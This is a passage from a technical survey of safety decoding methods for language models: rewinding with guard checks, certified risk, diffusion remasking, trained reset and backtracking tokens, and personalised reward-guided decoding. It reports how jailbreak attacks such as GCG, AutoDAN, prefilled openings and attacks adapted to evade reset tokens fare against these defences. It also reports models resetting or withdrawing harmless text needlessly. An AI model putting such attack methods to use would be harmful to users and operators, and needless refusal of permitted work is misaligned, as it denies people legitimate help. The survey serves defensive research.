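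Rewinding also takes more segments here than rejecting whole answers. If each opening and each continuation counts as one segment, rewinding takes about 6.6 segments on average, while rejecting whole answers takes four. Step-by-step checking took 20 segments instead of 10,240 in the introductory example because every segment there had the same chance of being harmless, whatever came before it. Under that condition, the two procedures also produce the same distribution of answers. The distributions differ whenever some accepted openings are riskier than others.

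With a perfect judge, both procedures produce only harmless answers, but they differ in safety when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts one harmful answer in ten and never rejects a harmless one. If the program rejects whole answers, 9% of the accepted answers are harmful. If it rewinds to the end of the opening, 24% are, because it keeps drawing continuations of A, and each draw gives the judge another chance to accept a harmful one. Nearly half of the accepted answers that begin with A are harmful.

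Phan and colleagues give a formula for the distribution their method produces. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens and sets the result to zero if any check fails. (As printed, it also leaves out the probability of the token at each checkpoint, which must be a slip.) In the example, this gives 0.05 for the harmless answers that start with A and 0.45 for those that start with B. These add up to 0.5, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing both by 0.5 makes them one, but the result is the 10% and 90% of whole-answer rejection. The correct formulas are

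whole-answer rejection: p(answer) ÷ Z

rewinding to the last checkpoint: p(segment 1) ÷ Z₁ × p(segment 2 | segment 1) ÷ Z₂ × …

for answers that pass every check, and zero for the rest. Z is the probability that an ordinary answer passes all the checks, and it is the same for every answer. Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the probabilities that the next segment passes, given the text before it. After opening A, Z₂ is 0.1, so dividing by it makes up for the risk of that opening and A keeps its original 50%.

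Researchers who make language models follow strict formats, such as valid computer code, have studied the same distortion. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which exactly one of three binary digits must be 1. If all sequences are equally likely before the rule is applied, the three valid ones (001, 010 and 100) should each have a probability of one third. A decoder that only blocks digits that would break the rule gives 100 a probability of one half, because it chooses the first digit evenly and cannot account for a 0 leaving two valid endings and a 1 leaving one.

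Rejecting whole answers avoids the distortion, but the number of draws it takes has no guaranteed limit, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number by recording invalid beginnings so that the model does not draw them again. *AdapTrack* (2025) goes back to an earlier choice and may replace it. In its example, a model writing code begins a function name with "matrix" and then gives 99.59% probability to an ending that would be invalid. Forcing a different ending would keep "matrix" even though it was likely mainly because of the invalid name. AdapTrack instead keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.91% and otherwise picks another opening, which reduces the overall probability of "matrix" from about 60% to 0.55%.

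A safety decoder can't easily copy this calculation. A program can test which next tokens would make a function name invalid, but finding that 90% of the continuations of an opening are harmful requires generating and judging many of them. A simpler remedy is to keep the regular checks and return to the start of the answer after every failure. This gives the same distribution as whole-answer rejection, as long as no harmless answer would fail a check along the way, and it avoids generating the rest of each failed answer. In the introductory example it would take 2,046 segments on average, about a fifth as many as drawing whole answers but a hundred times as many as rewinding one segment.

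Some experimental evidence suggests that the benefits of longer rewinds outweigh their drawbacks. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden from the user. A separate guard model checks the answer every 20 tokens, and if it finds harm, the program deletes the hidden tokens and the model writes new ones. This buffer keeps users from seeing text appear and then vanish, but they have to wait for 40 tokens at the start of an answer and again after every rewind.

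With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, deleting the buffer and sampling again, up to five times, reduced harmful answers only from 12.3% to 10.1%. The same model continuing the same text tends to write something similar. Hu and colleagues reduced the rate to 4.5% by having the model criticise its answer after a rewind and adding the criticism to the text, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". Adding only that opening phrase reduced it to 6.1%.

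They then compared two ways of spending more time. With a 20-token buffer, raising the limit from one retry to 28 left the rate at about 4.5%. With a single retry and buffers of up to 60 tokens, the rate fell to about 1%. This would make sense if the problem often starts more than 20 tokens before the guard detects it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewinding further, because a longer buffer also leaves room for a longer self-criticism.

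The same experiments support changing the model's behaviour only after a failed check. Contrastive decoding subtracts an unsafe model's token scores from the main model's. When Hu and colleagues applied it at full strength to every token, 6.6% of the answers were still harmful, and hardly any were better than GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts. Applying it only after a rewind lowered the harmful share to 4.6%, and about half of the answers were better than GPT-4o's.

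### A certificate for the average risk

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines rewinding with a statistical guarantee. After each claim, meaning a stretch of text that is complete in itself, a separate guard model scores the text. A claim ends where the model gives a high enough probability to a full stop or a new line, provided the claim has reached a minimum length. Unless the score for "safe" exceeds the score for every unsafe category by a set margin, the decoder deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. If the decoder gets stuck, it alters the model's stored intermediate results with random noise or masking to obtain more varied text.

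The guarantee comes from a trial run. The developer runs the decoder on calibration prompts and records the risk of each answer, defined as 1 minus the probability the guard assigns to "safe". Standard inequalities then limit how far the true average risk is likely to exceed the sample average. For example, if the sample average is 2% over 500 prompts, the true average is at most just under 4%, with 95% confidence. The proof covers only the average risk, although the theorem as printed reads like a limit on the risk of each answer.

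Kang and colleagues also show how to choose settings that keep the risk below a target. The developer tests every candidate setting, using a stricter test when there are more candidates, so that a setting is unlikely to pass by luck. With a target of 10%, the risk stayed below the target for all the settings in their experiments.

The certificate rests on two assumptions that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The first is that the guard classifies answers correctly. If it labels a harmful answer safe, the certificate also counts that answer as safe. By default, the same guard triggers the rewinds and measures the risk, so a decoder that rewrites each claim until the guard accepts it is bound to do well by this measure. The second assumption is that later prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A new type of jailbreak breaks this assumption, and the 4% no longer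 applies.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models with harmful requests and GCG suffixes, the optimised strings also used against RAIN. Their decoder had the lowest average risk of the six methods compared. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when the guard stored its results for claims it had already accepted. Choosing the safest of ten complete answers took over 40 seconds and had a higher risk.

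The paper also claims to prove that this kind of rewinding is equivalent to conditioning on safety. The proof assumes that once the guard judges the beginning of an answer harmful, it will also judge every continuation harmful. Real guards do not always meet this condition. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that guards that run during generation often block sensitive but harmless answers.

The theorem fails even when the assumption holds. In the example with two openings, the guard accepts both openings and rejects only finished answers, so the assumption is true. Under the theorem, A would account for 10% of the answers, but the algorithm rewinds only to the end of the opening, so A stays at 50%.

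The error is in how the proof counts rewinds. Let u be the probability that the next claim fails and v the probability that the model writes one particular claim that passes. The program can arrive at that claim at once, after one failure, after two, and so on, which gives

v + u·v + u²·v + … = v ÷ (1 − u)

Kang and colleagues multiply every term by an extra 1 − u, so their sum is just v, as if the model had never rewound. They then divide the whole product by the overall probability of a harmless answer, without deriving that step from the algorithm. For opening A, their calculation gives 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 10%, but the correct sum gives 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50%. The error does not affect the certificate, because the certificate depends on the risk measured in the trial run and not on how the decoder distributes its answers.

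### Erasing text without a left-to-right order

All these methods delete the end of a text, because each token depends on the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blank positions, called masks, and fills in several at each step, in any order, using the text on both sides. A program can therefore turn any part of the answer back into masks, which is called remasking, and keep the text that comes after it.

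Ordinary generation makes little use of this freedom. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, measured how long harmful tokens remained in LLaDA, an open diffusion model, by comparing the model's activations at each position with a direction associated with harm. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of the positions that looked risky when the model filled them still looked risky 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps.

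One defence checks the answer once, after the first 32 of 128 tokens. A probe with about 4,000 parameters classifies this block as safe or unsafe. If the block is unsafe, the program erases all of it and 80% of the user's prompt. The model then fills in the blanks again while the program steers it towards refusal by adding a fixed direction to its activations. The steering is stronger when the text looks more harmful.

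The hardest test was DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models that surrounds the blanks with harmful text. Lee and colleagues removed parts of the defence in turn and measured the attack success rate on LLaDA-8B:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.5% |
| Complete defence | 63.4% |
| Without steering | 73.5% |
| Without erasing the prompt | 82.0% |
| Without the check | 84.0% |

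Erasing the harmful block does almost nothing if the prompt stays intact, because the attacker's text leads the model back to a similar answer. The same can happen when an ordinary model rewinds to the start of its answer but keeps the jailbreak in its context. Even the complete defence let almost two-thirds of these attacks through. It worked much better against a long role-play instruction placed before the request, reducing the attack's success rate from 32.7% to 0.7%. On a second model, Dream-7B, the defence only slightly reduced the average success rate over three attacks, from 18.5% to 17.3%, while a simple safety reminder in the prompt reduced it to 15.8%.

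Early checks were more effective than late ones. The DIJA attack succeeded 59.3% of the time with a check a quarter of the way through the answer and 76% of the time with a check at the end. In another test, checking after every block instead of only the first lowered the attack's success rate from 59.3% to 52.6% but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%. Lee and colleagues consider this gain too small to justify the added computation, although a developer more worried about attacks than about computation could reasonably decide otherwise.

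Erasing more of the prompt also made the defence stronger. When the erased share rose from 60% to 100%, the attack success rate fell from 77.9% to 26.5%, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. However, the refusal rate doesn't measure whether an answer still addresses the question. The model fills in the erased parts of the prompt, so after a false alarm it may give a fluent, harmless answer to a question the user never asked.

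## Training a model to withdraw its own text

A developer can also train the model to decide when to withdraw text. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a special RESET token to the model's vocabulary. If the model starts a harmful answer, it can write RESET and begin again. The program then deletes everything up to and including that token before returning the answer. The model computes a probability for RESET at every position, as it does for any other token, so no program has to interrupt it to request an evaluation.

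The first draft disappears from the output but stays in the model's context, so the model isn't continuing from an earlier point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping the rejected draft in context may help the model write a safer one. The rejected draft can also prompt the model to write something different, which Hu and colleagues found it seldom does when it resamples from the same text.

Researchers had already trained models to delete their own text for purposes other than safety. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) uses a backspace token that removes the preceding token. When the researchers added a random token to the end of a prompt, the model usually deleted it at once. In one case it kept the random word "operations", which happened to make sense, and went on to quote an operations manager. *Reviser* (2026) describes models with a delete action. The tokens they deleted had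 a median probability of 0.002, compared with 0.085 for those they kept. The paper calls this local clean-up, not evidence of better text. Harmful text can be fluent and probable, so a model needs different training to withdraw it.

### How a model learns to reset

Each training example contains a request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, checks random openings of the unsafe answer until it finds one that is already unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises

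loss = −log p(RESET + safe answer | request + unsafe opening) − log p(safe answer | request)

The unsafe opening appears only after the conditioning bar, as context. This technique, known as masking, trains the model to continue from the opening without training it to write the opening itself.

The supervised stage had little effect. On the safety test prompts, Llama-3-8B reset only 0.2% of its answers and Gemma-2-2B only 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They used two kinds of pairs:

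- An unsafe opening followed by RESET and a safe answer is better than the complete unsafe answer.
- A safe answer is better than its own opening followed by RESET and an unsafe answer.

The reset rates rose to 49.9% for Llama and 60.6% for Gemma. DPO compares how far training has shifted the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Both answers begin with the same opening, so its probability cancels out and this stage doesn't reward harmful openings either.

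The second kind of pair only weakly discourages needless resets. Its worse answer contains a needless reset and also ends in harmful text, so the model can learn to avoid the harmful text and still reset too often. In one of the paper's examples, the Llama model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair with safe text both before and after the reset, which would discourage needless resets, but they did not try it.

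The comparison models were trained on the same data without RESET. The first two rows below use 1,033 harmful requests, and every figure is the share of harmful answers.

| Test | Gemma, no RESET | Gemma, RESET | Llama, no RESET | Llama, RESET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Attacker writes the answer's opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
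| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| GCG adapted to RESET | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The abstract gives 6.1% for the Llama baseline, which doesn't match the results table. With ten sampled answers per request, the Llama model with RESET gave at least one harmful answer to 16% of requests, compared with 66% without it. Llama Guard 2 selected the training pairs, chose the unsafe openings and labelled the test answers, so a type of harm it misses could be absent from both the training and the measurement.

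Zhang and colleagues tested an attack designed against their own method, which Li and colleagues did not do for RAIN. The attack optimises a suffix to make the model produce harmful text while keeping the probability of RESET below about 0.7% at every position. If the model resets anyway, the attack adds the rejected draft to its target and continues optimising. The adapted attack was less effective than ordinary GCG on Gemma and only slightly more effective on Llama. AutoDAN, which ignores RESET, was more effective than the adapted attack on both models, so a better adapted attack could succeed more often.

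### Withdrawing only the harmful part

A reset discards the whole answer, which is reasonable when the request itself is harmful but wasteful when a model has written pages of good code and then one offensive comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage. The model writes a token that marks the type of violation, repeats the harmful passage word for word, writes a second token and then gives a replacement.

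One test used 100 answers that began harmlessly and then turned toxic, with the attacker supplying the text up to that point. Gemma2 9B produced harmful continuations in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction tuning, 45% with a reset method and 9% with BSAFE. The test examples closely resembled BSAFE's training data, which gave it an advantage over the reset method.

Repeating the harmful passage takes time. It also weakens the masking, because the model has to learn to write the second occurrence, whereas the first is only context.

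Several of the same researchers replaced this format a year later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) have the model write two tokens, one for the category of harm and one for the number of tokens to delete. If the last 40 tokens of a 300-token answer are harmful, the model writes the category and "backtrack by 40", the program removes those 40 from the output, and the model continues from there. Under BSAFE, the model would have repeated the 40 tokens first, and a reset would have removed all 300. As with RESET, the deleted text stays in the model's context.

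A number that is too small leaves part of the harmful passage, and one that is too large removes good text, so the training data needs exact boundaries. Gemma2 27B wrote the original BSAFE data, which consisted of 128,000 questions with answers that turned harmful, along with the corrections. Sel, Keshava and colleagues found that the questions were generic and the answers mediocre. When Gemini 2.0 compared a model trained on this data with an ordinary instruction-tuned one, it preferred the BSAFE model in only 28.2% of cases. This loss did not show up in the BSAFE paper, which measured usefulness with mathematics problems, on which the scores hardly changed.

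The newer recipe, BSAFE+, works in the opposite direction:

1. The model to be trained answers ordinary questions from chat datasets.
2. A language model inserts a harmful passage into each answer at a random point where it fits the context.
3. The training target after that passage is the category token, the command to delete it, and the rest of the original answer.

The researchers know exactly where the harmful passage starts, and the safe continuation is in the model's own style. Gemini 2.0 preferred the BSAFE+ model in 49.4% of comparisons with the ordinary one, so almost all of the quality loss disappeared. (As printed, the training formula leaves the inserted passage out of the model's input. The command would then delete safe text, so this is presumably a slip.)

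### Setting the threshold for each category

Since the signal is a token, an operator can make it more or less likely by adding a constant b to its logit, which multiplies its odds by eᵇ. With b = −5, the odds fall by a factor of about 148, so under greedy decoding the model resets only if RESET was originally at least about 148 times as probable as the next candidate. Zhang and colleagues found that this setting removed most of the delay from resets while keeping the model about as safe, which suggests that the model was very confident in most of the useful resets. With b = −20, the model gave twice as many harmful answers.

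BSAFE and its successor have a separate token for each category, so an operator can adjust them individually. Sel, Li and colleagues give the example of a medical researcher who wants to turn off a rule against medical information but keep the others. Neither paper measures how well this works. An answer can violate several rules at once, so a model with its health token suppressed might still withdraw the same passage as "dangerous content".

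### What the reinforcement learning rewards

BSAFE+ teaches the model to react to passages that another model has inserted. In the next stage, the model writes its own answers and a separate language model, called the critic, marks any violations. The critic's verdict determines the reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a harmless answer without withdrawing anything | +1 |
| Withdraws a harmful passage and finishes with a safe, useful answer | +1 |
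| Withdraws a harmful passage but finishes badly | −0.2 |
| Withdraws a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in the answer | −1 |

The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training also continues on the BSAFE+ examples, with a weight of 0.1, so that the model keeps using the format.

These rewards imply a threshold for withdrawing text. Suppose the passage just written is harmful with probability q, the rest of the answer would be harmless, and a repair succeeds with probability s. Withdrawing then has the higher expected reward if

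q · (1.2s + 0.8) > 1.5 · (1 − q)

This holds when q is above 43% if repairs always succeed, or above 52% if they succeed half the time. A developer who considered a missed violation ten times as bad as a needless withdrawal would have to change the rewards to lower the threshold to about 9%.

The table also gives a successful repair the same reward as an answer that was harmless throughout, so the model has little reason to avoid harmful drafts if it can reliably repair them. A withdrawal counts as necessary if the deleted text contains any violation, so a command that deletes 200 good tokens along with one bad sentence can still earn the full reward, provided the remaining answer is coherent and useful.

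Sel, Keshava and colleagues do not name the critic. They tested it on 100 answers they had constructed by hand, and its accuracy was 97.6% to 98.0%, depending on the prompt. The 100 answers included 43 high-severity, 38 medium-severity and 19 low-severity violations, so the set seems to have contained no harmless answers, and a critic that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test shows that the critic finds violations, but it does not measure false alarms, which would teach the model to withdraw harmless text.

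### Safety and usefulness after training

The researchers trained five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. In "middle filling", the attacker inserts harmful text partway through an otherwise harmless answer. Circuit Breakers, a competing method, disrupts the model's internal representations when the model is about to write something harmful. The figures are attack success rates, with ranges across the five models.

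| Method | Harmful requests | Middle filling | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% | 65.6% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without withdrawal | 22–25% | 61–72% | 62.6% | 38.3% |
| Circuit Breakers | 17–21% | 13–18% | 10.7% | 13.4% |
| BSAFE+ alone | 14–17% | 3–6% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| BSAFE+ and reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

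BSAFE+ alone was enough against middle filling, which is unsurprising because its training examples closely resemble the attack. Reinforcement learning made the largest difference on plain harmful requests, where the model writes the harmful text itself. The second row suggests that the option of withdrawing text matters a lot, but the gain in that row is so small that the baseline may not have been strong.

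The researchers also blocked the withdrawal tokens in a finished model. This raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 1% to 18%, not far below the instruction-tuned model's 24%. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of answers raised the rate to 7%. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning also teaches the model to avoid writing harmful text, but by this measure most of the gain comes from repairing it afterwards.

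An adaptive version of GCG that also suppresses the withdrawal tokens did no better than ordinary GCG. The same kind of attack had been weaker than AutoDAN against RESET, but Sel, Keshava and colleagues do not report testing AutoDAN. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within about half a point of the original models' scores. The researchers compared the quality of open-ended answers only for the data recipes, not for the models after reinforcement learning.

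Later training can weaken behaviour a developer has trained into the weights. *MetaDefense* (2025), which presents a competing defence, tested the reset method on a 3-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on data that was one-tenth harmful. The method still worked reasonably well against direct requests, but much less well against unseen jailbreak templates. Sel, Li and colleagues propose keeping the probabilities of the withdrawal tokens fixed during fine-tuning wherever BSAFE assigns them more than 1%, and training the model normally elsewhere. With this protection, 7.7% of attacks with a prefilled opening succeeded on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, compared with 80.3% under an earlier protection that covers only the first few tokens. This helps a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers, but someone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune without the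 protection.

### Training cost, delay and needless withdrawals

Training with BSAFE+ and reinforcement learning took about 800 GPU hours per model. Prompted self-evaluation needs no training but uses more GPU time per answer. If an ordinary answer takes two seconds of GPU time, RAIN, which uses four times as much, adds six seconds, and the trained model makes up for its training time after 480,000 answers. A light check that adds 12% takes only 0.24 seconds more, so the trained model would have to write 12 million answers to make up for the same training time. Changing the rules also requires new training.

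A trained signal causes delay only when the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the safety prompts, resets delayed the first word of the final answer by one second on average and reduced output per second by about 12%. The model almost never reset on ordinary prompts. Deleting by number saved about 70 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE, or 2.5 to 3.5 seconds at typical speeds.

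Many of the resets on safety prompts were probably unnecessary. The Llama model reset half of its answers, but this lowered the share of harmful answers by only 3.7 percentage points from that of the model without RESET. By that rough measure, about one reset in 13 prevented a harmful answer. Sel, Keshava and colleagues penalise unnecessary withdrawals during training but do not report how often the trained model makes them.

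The model is more likely to wrongly withdraw a harmless answer when the answer is long, because it can withdraw text at any token. Under sampling, a withdrawal token with a 0.1% probability at each position would appear at least once in 39% of harmless 500-token answers. Lowering the token's logit by 5 would reduce that share to about 0.3%. A judge prompted every 32 tokens would have 16 chances to make the same mistake in an answer of that length. No experiment compares the two approaches on legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, where false alarms matter most.

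### When the user has already seen the text

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Deleting text from the final output doesn't help if the user has already read it, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) points out that a single unsafe token can be enough to expose harmful information. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes Microsoft's Copilot writing answers to users and then abruptly removing them.

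According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a service that checks only finished answers must either show text at once and risk having to withdraw it, or delay every answer until the check is done. Commercial services offer both options for checks made while the text is being written. Amazon's Bedrock service, by default, holds each chunk of text until its filter has scanned it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Microsoft announced an asynchronous filter for its Azure OpenAI service that returns text immediately.

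The same choice applies to prompted and trained withdrawal. Progressive Self-Reflection could hold back 32 tokens until the next check, so no unchecked text would reach the user. With RESET, the token can appear at any point, so the whole answer is provisional until the model finishes. Sel, Keshava and colleagues propose "a small buffer", but their figures suggest it would need to be fairly large. Rewriting their corrections in BSAFE's format, which repeats the deleted text, would have added 75 to 79 tokens on average, so the deleted passages were probably about that long. With a 40-token buffer, a user would already have seen about 35 tokens of a 75-token passage. A buffer large enough for the whole passage would delay the start of every answer by around three seconds at the speeds they assume.

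In the blocking experiment, 18% of harmful requests led to harmful text when the model could not withdraw it, and 1% when it could, so the model probably writes and then deletes harmful text for about one harmful request in six. An attacker could record the stream and keep the deleted text.

Other systems do not remove text they have already generated. *SafeRI* (2026) trains vision-language models to stop before a harmful passage with a phrase such as "I should stop here" and continue safely, but its intervention is "not retroactive". Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* describes responses that end partway with the stop reason "refusal". The developer's application must handle the partial text, explain the refusal to the user, and remove or rephrase the refused turn before continuing.

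### Whose judgement the model applies

After training, the model decides alone when to withdraw text, so this is self-evaluation in the sense used for RAIN. But it learned its criteria for withdrawal from Llama Guard 2, Gemma2 27B or the unnamed critic. RAIN relies on the model's existing concept of harm, whereas here a developer adds a particular definition and trains the model to act on it.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe lines of thought. A separate guard model locates the point where each one became unsafe, and another verifier rewards the model for recovering from there. The trained model steers its reasoning back to safety without deleting anything.

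The model doesn't copy all of its critic's errors, however. When Sel, Keshava and colleagues replaced their critic with LLaMA 3 8B, which was 82.0% accurate on their test set, the attack success rate on harmful requests rose only from 1–2% to 2–4%. Errors can cancel out over many training examples if they are occasional, but not if the critic makes them consistently. The critic is instructed, for example, to treat "she" as a violation when an answer refers to a registered nurse, and to replace it with "they". A model trained this way may learn to withdraw the word for every user. An operator could make withdrawals in that category less frequent, but only new training would change what the category covers.

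## Self-evaluation compared with customised reward models for personal preferences

RAIN could adapt answers to personal tastes because its operator can rewrite the judging prompt for each user, whereas a model trained to withdraw text applies the same rules to everyone. The main alternative is a customised reward model, which either learns the preferences of one person or group or takes a description of them as part of its input.

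### Swapping the question

Li and colleagues tested a change of goal on IMDB film reviews. The model received the opening words of a review and had to finish it in a positive tone. The judging prompt asked whether the review was positive, meaning that the reviewer liked the film. The exploration and similarity constants were the same as in the safety experiments. The table shows the share of positive reviews for three models with 7 billion parameters each. Alpaca, like Vicuna, is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA.

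| Model | Ordinary decoding | RAIN | Judge accuracy that would explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 62.1% | 82.1% | 74% |
| Alpaca 7B | 72.5% | 94.4% | 86% |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.4% | 89.1% | 82% |

The last column reverses the filter formula used above for harmlessness to give the accuracy a judge would need to produce the same gain by simply filtering complete reviews. For LLaMA 7B's gain on harmlessness, the same calculation gives only 56%. How well a small model can judge its own text therefore depends a great deal on the question. The model seems to be much better at telling whether a reviewer liked a film than whether an answer is harmful, perhaps because reviewers usually say plainly whether they liked it.

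Li and colleagues compared RAIN only with ordinary continuation. They did not test an obvious alternative, which was to ask the models for a positive review. Alpaca and Vicuna can follow instructions, so this might have worked nearly as well and taken much less computation.

The sentiment test shows that the goal can change with the prompt, but it does not show that the model can judge on behalf of a particular person. The test targets a positive tone, which is not a personal preference. Most readers would agree on whether a reviewer liked a film, but they would disagree on whether an explanation is too long or a joke is funny.

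### What a description of the user leaves out

A prompt can only contain preferences that somebody has put into words. *Drift* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) cites psychological research suggesting that people find this difficult and that what they say they want often differs from what they choose. It gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of real users' choices between chatbot answers. One user asked about the American Civil War and preferred an answer that mentioned differences of opinion to one that stressed the chatbot's neutrality. Few people would think to write this preference down in advance, and RAIN's judge cannot take it into account unless someone does.

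A model may misjudge a user's preferences even when the prompt describes the user. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave language models personas, or descriptions of people, and asked what those people would prefer. The models' verdicts agreed poorly and inconsistently with the people's real preferences. When the models could also state how certain they were, they did about as well as humans judging on somebody else's behalf, and better than those humans on the cases where the models were very certain. The personas may be part of the problem, since a short description often contains too little information for anyone to predict a choice.

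RAIN could use this finding by scoring uncertain verdicts as 0. At present, a 0 indicates a bias towards one letter but not necessarily doubt about the user. RAIN would also have to judge unfinished text. *Persona-judge* (2025), which proposes using a model's own judgments of single tokens for personal alignment, notes that earlier work on personalised judges mostly dealt with complete outputs.

### Adding a reward to each token

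A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and doesn't need a description of what they want. The usual model of such choices, by Bradley and Terry, is

p(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward. If A scores one point more than B, people should choose it 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices in the data.

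Pooling everyone's choices hides the differences between people. If 70% of users prefer a short answer and 30% a long one, the best-fitting reward is 0.85 points higher for the short answer. This predicts the overall shares correctly, but a decoder that follows it will always give the short answer, even to the 30% who prefer the long one.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use a reward model to steer a frozen language model without customising it. Their method, Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, takes the k most likely next tokens at each step and scores each of them:

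score of a token = the language model's output for it + w · r(text so far, with the token added)

The "output" can be the token's log-probability or its logit. Both lead to the same choice, because at any step they differ by the same amount for every token. The weight w determines how much the reward counts. With w = 1.5, as in most of the tests, a token ten times less likely than the most likely token needs a reward about 1.5 points higher to score above it.

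ARGS chooses each token using a reward score for the unfinished text, and it does not look ahead or rewind. With ten candidates per step, a 128-token answer requires 1,280 reward scores.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B with prompts from the HH dataset. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, but the same reward model had guided the choice of tokens. GPT-4 provided a more independent check on 300 prompts. It rated ARGS as equal to or better than greedy decoding on 64.33% of them, and as equal to or better than sampling from the 40 most likely tokens on 54.33%, so it preferred sampling on almost 46%.

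Raising the weight eventually made the answers less coherent, and beyond a certain point even the average reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight makes the model choose tokens that score well immediately but lead to a worse answer. RAIN's lookahead addresses this problem but requires more computation. With a 2.7-billion-parameter model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

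### Training a reward model for a domain

The simplest way to customise the reward is to continue training the reward model on one group's choices. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) tests this in four domains: academic work, business, entertainment, and literature and art. ChatGPT helped generate the preferred answers for each domain, so the data represents a language model's approximation of what users in that domain want.

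To train a customised reward model, the developer prepares a language model, trains it as a reward model on general preferences, and then fine-tunes it on the preferences of one domain. Fine-tuning can damage what the model learned from the general preferences, so a reward model for novelists might stop penalising factual errors. Adding more general preference data remedied this in the experiments, as did training the model to imitate the preferred answers as well as rank them.

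This approach gives each group its own reward model, but training one for each individual would be expensive. A service with a million users could hardly train a million reward models, and most users would provide too few choices to train one.

### A preference as a vector

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, avoid this by using one reward model for all users. PAD stands for Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time. The reward model receives a description of the preference and turns it into a vector w, a list of weights. It also describes each candidate token by a list of features, and the token's reward is the weighted sum of those features. The decoder then chooses the token with the highest value of

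log p(token) + β · w · log(π̂(token) ÷ π̂_ref(token))

where p is the base model's probability and β is the strength of personalisation. The last logarithm is the list of features. It compares the trained reward model, π̂, with the model it started from, π̂_ref, so a feature is positive if training made the token more likely in that respect. When the preference changes, only w changes.

Suppose a text begins "Photosynthesis is" and PAD uses two features, one for expert language and one for simple language. The base model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 (log-probability −0.51) and "how" a probability of 0.3 (log-probability −1.20). The expert and simple features are 0.5 and 0 for "the", and −0.2 and 1.2 for "how". For a user who wants simple language, w is (0, 1). With β at 1, "the" scores −0.51 and "how" scores 0, so the text might continue "how plants make food". For a user who wants expert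 language, w is (1, 0), and "the" scores higher, at −0.01 against −1.40 for "how". These numbers are invented, and PAD's real features may not correspond to anything a person could name.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model in two stages. They first held w fixed while the model learned general features, then froze those features and trained only the layer that produces w. The descriptions came from synthetic user prompts. PAD therefore needs a stated preference, as RAIN does, and cannot infer one that the user has not mentioned.

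The most informative comparison in their experiments is with preference prompting, which only tells the base model what the user wants. The table shows results for prompts from the P-Soups dataset, with the model aiming for one quality at a time or all three at once. Each cell gives the win rate as judged by GPT-4, apparently against the base model without personalisation, followed by the score from a separate reward model for that quality.

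| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, one quality | 70%, 0.82 | 90%, 0.87 | 74%, −0.79 | 78%, 0.30 |
| PAD, one quality | 74%, 1.31 | 92%, 1.03 | 88%, 1.50 | 84%, 1.28 |
| Prompting, all three | 70%, 0.84 | 87%, 0.98 | 71%, −1.28 | 76%, 0.18 |
| PAD, all three | 63%, 0.96 | 87%, 0.85 | 83%, 0.75 | 78%, 0.85 |

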